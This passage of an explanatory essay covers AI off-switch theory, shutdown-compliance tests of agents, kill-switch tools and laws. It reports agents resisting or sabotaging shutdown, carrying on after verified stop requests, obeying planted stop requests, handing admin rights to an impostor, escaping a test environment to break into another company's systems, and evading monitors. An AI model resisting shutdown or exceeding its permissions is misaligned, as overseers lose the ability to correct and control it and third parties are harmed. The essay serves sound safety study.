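The human knows what the action is worth to her, though she can't write down her preferences in full. A rational human allows the action if it would help her and presses the switch if it would harm her. By Theorem 1, waiting for such a human is never worse than the other two moves. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

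Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 7 − 6 = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is harmful, so waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving its switch alone, which is the expected harm the human prevents (0.3 × 20).

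This depends on the press carrying information about the action's value. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of that value, waiting would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act. An agent that regards its overseers as a random hazard, like the rain in the warehouse robot's case, has no reason to wait for them.

### When the human makes mistakes

People don't always press the right button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a formula in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and they assume that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both assumptions. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

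0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This exceeds the value of acting, which is 1, only when e is below 6/13, or about 0.46. So in this example the robot should wait even for a rather unreliable human. The type of mistake also matters, and Wängberg and colleagues give each type its own probability. If the human never lets a harmful action through, the robot should wait unless she blocks more than about 86% of the good ones.

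The margin shrinks quickly as the robot grows more confident, as the same calculation shows.

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 will bypass a human who might make any mistake, because it expects that her decision can only lower that value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds, in a related model, that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

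An agent is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But the same reasoning would lead the car to bypass a competent adult if it wrongly believed that she was often mistaken, or if it was wrongly sure of itself, whereas a factory e-stop works for whoever presses it.

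Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with different levels of uncertainty and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick out a good action to propose, and the loss grew with the number of actions available. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), later work by Milli and others showed that a robot with a good model of an imperfect human's preferences can serve that person better than one that follows orders literally.

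### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about its goal gives an agent a reason to accept correction. Soares and colleagues had already argued in 2015 that such an agent can still resist the most important correction, a change to how it learns what people want. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, thinking they can simply express their dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, so it investigates, but it isn't open to the idea that satisfaction was the wrong measure. It would still resist being turned off, because it would then have to stop drugging people.

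*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this kind of error. An action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, so it is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. One system in ten has a programming error that flips the minus sign, so it calculates 2 + 52θ and expects either 2 or 54. A safe alternative is worth 1. The faulty system is uncertain about θ and can learn about it from the human, but the action looks better than the alternative either way, so an order to shut down does not change its choice. The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which subtracts 2.5 from the expected value. Since the human can never gain more than 2, no instructions can make the system worth using.

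If the programmers instead hard-code shutdown, so that the system obeys the order whatever it calculates, the human can get an expected value of 0.9 by telling it to take the safe alternative and shutting it down if it disobeys. This works only if the system can't avoid the situations in which the order applies. Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain agents are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". That seems right, because a button is meant for cases where the designers got something wrong, and Theorem 1 holds only if they got the agent's prior beliefs and its model of the human right.

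*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions two other assumptions. An agent might not value learning, in which case the information in a press of the switch gives it no reason to wait. Even if it does value learning, it might not learn what people actually prefer.

### When the robot knows more than the human

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that even a robot that shares a perfectly rational human's goals may do best to bypass her.

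In their example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant has obtained some code and knows whether it is of the legacy or modern type, which she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
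|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. On version 1.0 she expects a payoff of −1 and refuses, while on version 2.0 she expects +2 and agrees, so the average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average payoff is then 1 for legacy code and 2.5 for modern code, or 1.75 overall. This is the best strategy, and under it the assistant bypasses its off switch half the time.

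It would help if the assistant could tell her the type of code. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial measures, however, may make the assistant defer less. In one variant, this happens when the human gets more precise information about her own system. In another, allowing the assistant one extra message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

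They also prove that an assistant that knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that a robot with another source of information may disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, a robot that could find out for itself which one applied would get 7 without the human, and would prefer this to waiting for a human who makes mistakes. The most knowledgeable systems therefore have the least incentive to keep the switch, and people may also find their mistakes hardest to spot.

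In all these games, the human's decision counts only if the robot chooses to wait for it, so her press works like a stop request. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) makes this explicit in a version with many rounds. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts it or checks its plan. She cannot override an agent that acts without asking. Both learn from experience. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava, the simulated human learned to check its plans there, and the safety violations stopped. The game excludes overrides to represent highly autonomous systems in which forcing a stop would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends entirely on the agent's willingness to ask.

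## Can the AI systems of 2026 be stopped as a machine can?

In most tests, the AI agents of 2026 stop when somebody asks them to, though some carry on even after confirming that the request is genuine. People can also stop an agent without its agreement by cutting off its access to other systems. This works only if somebody notices the problem in time and controls the right accounts or servers.

### Asking an agent to stop

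In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven language models respond to a stop request in the middle of a task. They started with an agent's log, which holds its instructions, messages and the results of its commands. They cut the log off at some point, added the stop request and asked the model for its next response.

The logs came from three settings. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software projects, and in Terminal-Bench 2 they carry out difficult tasks by typing commands. SWE-chat is a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. The researchers used 50 tasks or sessions from each setting, six versions of the request and ten cut-off points, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

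One request was a plain order to stop. The others were notices of an emergency halt by a human overseer, an urgent failure elsewhere that required the computing resources, a shutdown signal, the cancellation of the task, or a budget that was 95% spent. The agent could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted the agent as non-compliant if it postponed or refused the shutdown, or kept issuing commands.

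The agents failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% of those in the developers' sessions and 3.6% of those on Terminal-Bench 2. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench 2, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting. In roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests (0.5%), the agent confirmed that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. Most of the non-compliant agents in the two benchmarks issued their next command without refusing or asking for more time, so an operator who watched only for refusals would miss them.

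The e-stop circuit described earlier would have about a 0.13% chance of failing within 20 years of continuous running (7.35 × 10⁻⁹ × 175,200 hours). The best models come close to that, but a contactor fails more or less at random, whereas an agent's failures cluster in particular situations. In the developers' sessions, Qwen disobeyed 6.1% of all requests, but it disobeyed the plainest one, which began "Stop now, please," 18.2% of the time. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will respond when someone needs it to stop in a particular emergency.

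### Whose orders should an agent obey?

Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, so that the stop request arrived as ordinary text from an unknown sender. In another test, they hid a false stop request, which the agent was supposed to ignore, in files and database results that it read while working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Disobeyed, with signature check | Disobeyed, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
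|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, the models that most readily obeyed their operators also tended to obey impostors. Fable 5 almost never obeyed a planted request, but it also disobeyed nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. The check seems to help a great deal, but it came with instructions naming the trusted operator, which may account for part of the improvement.

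It is right that anyone can use an e-stop, because whoever presses it normally has to be near the machine, where they can see the danger, and the machine's designers have tried to make stopping safe. A written request to stop an AI agent can come from anywhere, including a file that an attacker has left for the agent to find. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

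Checking identities solves this problem but shuts out bystanders. In one of Perez's hypothetical cases, an agent controlling a connected oven lets it overheat, and the only person in the kitchen is a child who has no account. The oven has no mechanical stop that the child could use instead.

### Why do some agents carry on?

Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. They found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this.

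In *Self Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) investigated a similar set-up at Google DeepMind. A model worked through some maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would shut it down. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, without even trying to save its answers first. By this strict measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied 7% of the time when nobody had mentioned shutdown in advance, and 84% when it had been instructed to allow shutdown.

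The instructions still didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority, the model complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so again when they told it that a newer model would replace it and its own copy would be wiped. It also complied every time the shutdown came after it had finished the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive.

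They don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and a true failure rate of about 0.3% could still produce 1,000 runs without a failure. Schlatter's team had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't end it. According to Perez, most models in those experiments became more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Developers would normally expect an instruction there to carry more weight.

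In the comments on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post, one reader objected that the result doesn't remove the original worry. A model that works out that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task, and acts on that, is already following the reasoning that researchers feared. A clear instruction may outweigh this reasoning in one case, the reader argued, but nobody can list every harmful action that might help with a task. One of the authors replied that the source of the goal matters a great deal. If a model takes its goal from its instructions, people can limit that goal in the same instructions, but this may not work on a goal that the model carries from one situation to the next.

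The objection is right about the theory. For these models, unfinished maths problems can play the same role as the coffee in Russell's example. But the experiments also give some support to the reply, because the models complied once the instructions were clear. Clear instructions help a developer who knows which conflicts to expect, but an off switch also has to work in cases that nobody foresaw.

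Doubt about the sender explains part of the non-compliance in Biyani and colleagues' tests. In 39% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent called the request suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which rarely checked the request's signature. But doubt can't explain why an agent carries on after verifying a request. Kimi K3 verified one request, then postponed the shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted a finished repair. It answered a budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", treating an order to stop as a deadline. On SWE-bench Verified, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason, and a stated reason isn't necessarily the real cause.

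Some of the non-compliance may be due to misunderstanding. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, the AI system agreed to stop but chose the command to postpone.

### What the tests leave out

An emergency stop has to hold until somebody resets it, but the replays don't show whether a model that chose to stop would have stayed stopped. The researchers blocked the agents' commands and recorded only what each model would have done next, so no model actually shut anything down.

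The agents also could not influence whether the request arrived. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant. Their tests cover only goals that people gave the agent for the task, and an agent that had picked up a harmful goal during training might resist more.

Another problem with staged tests is that models may recognise them. In one version of an experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, Gemini was instructed to allow the shutdown but failed to comply in 16% of runs. In 89% of those failures, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to a person in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early and assumes the message is another puzzle. Such a model might behave better in a real emergency, or it might mistake the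 emergency for a test.

Nobody knows how often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios in which the rate of resistance was about 16%, far below the rates in scenarios built to pressure models. Resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour in that benchmark. Agents more often went beyond their task in small steps that each looked sensible.

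### Cutting off access

A model can act only through software that people control, so they can stop it regardless of its preferences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't restore Fable 5 worldwide until 1 July. The withdrawal didn't depend on the models' cooperation, but the only stop available was much broader than the order required and cut off American users as well.

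Some products let an operator choose more precisely what to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. These options are rather like an e-stop's span of control, though they cover only what the operator's company manages.

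An AI system can extend well beyond that. Axios notes that a powerful system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". Perez explains the difficulty by distinguishing four kinds of stop:

- On an escalator, the danger is visible, anyone may press the button and stopping is usually safe.
- In a process plant, trained operators have to shut things down in a set order.
- On a railway, stopping one train affects others, so a passenger's alarm has to reach the driver, and controllers have to protect the trains behind.
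- With AI agents, the developer, the company using the agent and the owner of the servers can each stop a part, but none of them can stop the whole.

An AI agent can combine the difficulties of the other three. Stopping it in one place may leave it running in another, and tasks it has already scheduled or instructions it has already sent may still take effect after it stops.

Good engineering makes AI systems harder to stop. An e-stop deliberately creates a single point from which the whole machine can be shut down. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay prompted by a question from British Foreign Office officials, points out that software engineers try to eliminate any single point whose failure would bring down the whole service, and even plan for somebody pulling the power supply from some of the machines.

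The essay adds that digital systems are easy to copy and that people come to depend on them. Anyone whose livelihood relies on a service has a reason to oppose switching it off, and it is no longer obvious who "we" means in the essay's title. A factory owner also loses money by stopping a production line, but seldom needs the agreement of other companies or the public.

### Noticing in time

Arnold and Scheutz, in *The "big red button" is too late*, argue that even with a button no AI system could resist, the harder problem would be detecting the misbehaviour in the first place. They imagine a self-driving car that keeps learning on the road and gradually stops recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions, because slowing down for them delays it. Nothing looks like an emergency until the car speeds through a junction. They want the button to be only one form of back-up, much as ISO treats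 the e-stop as a complement to other safeguards.

Their alternative is to test a system continually in simulated situations while keeping it unaware of the tests. This would catch some problems earlier, but it depends on simulations that the system can't tell from reality. Gemini's suspicions in the maths experiment suggest such simulations are difficult to build.

A company may learn late that its AI system needs to be stopped, as happened in July 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. So while Hugging Face was defending its systems, the company best placed to switch off the agents didn't know it needed to.

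According to Axios, OpenAI has since begun using an AI monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Because a pause is the default, staff also don't have to prove danger before they act.

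But monitors miss things. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, and published the results in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

### How often does anybody stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez fixed the questions before the models began, settled disagreements by a set procedure, and judged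 the hard cases personally.

AI was central in 1,213 incidents, and in about 80% of those no person or mechanism stopped the system. Among incidents where a stop was possible but absent, those involving deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores usually had somebody with a practical way to intervene, but nobody with clear authority to do so. Those involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system.

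In many of the cases behind the 80% figure, there was no switch to press, so the figure doesn't mean that off switches fail four times out of five. The database contains only publicly reported incidents, so it may miss cases where a company quietly halted a system before it did much damage, which would make stops look rarer than they are. Two language models may make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a classification is right. Incidents involving agents were rare, and stops were more common among the more autonomous systems, so the overall figure is a poor guide to agents.

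### Stop buttons in the rules for AI

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023), a catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, adapts a clause of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots. The guideline requires any AI application that could do serious harm to have a stop function that overrides everything else, shuts down the threats from the parts it controls and stays active until somebody explicitly resets it. Developers have to justify any limit on who may use the stop function.

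The catalogue differs from the e-stop standard in one respect, which is that users need to be taught what a sudden shutdown may cause, because it can itself be dangerous. ISO leaves that question to the machine's designers.

The European Union's AI Act similarly requires, in Article 14(4)(e), that the "stop" button or equivalent on a high-risk system let it "come to a halt in a safe state". *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems compliant while they run, applies this to cases such as robots that move patients. The robot would first try to hand over to a qualified person. If that took too long, it would make a controlled stop, with or without cutting the power afterwards. Only a breach of its most basic safety limits could justify cutting the power at once. *ARC-2* leaves open whether withdrawing a system's authority to act counts as a safety function. If it does, it would need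 a reliability rating like an e-stop circuit's.

Perez objects that the Act requires a stop button without saying who may order its use, on what evidence, or what counts as a safe state. Perez examined 40 laws, policies and other AI governance documents. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when a system may resume.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

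The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", which *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer didn't intend. To issue an order, officials would still need to know whose model it was, and in July nobody knew that for four days. The bill had not become law by 26 November, when *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers before the session ended.
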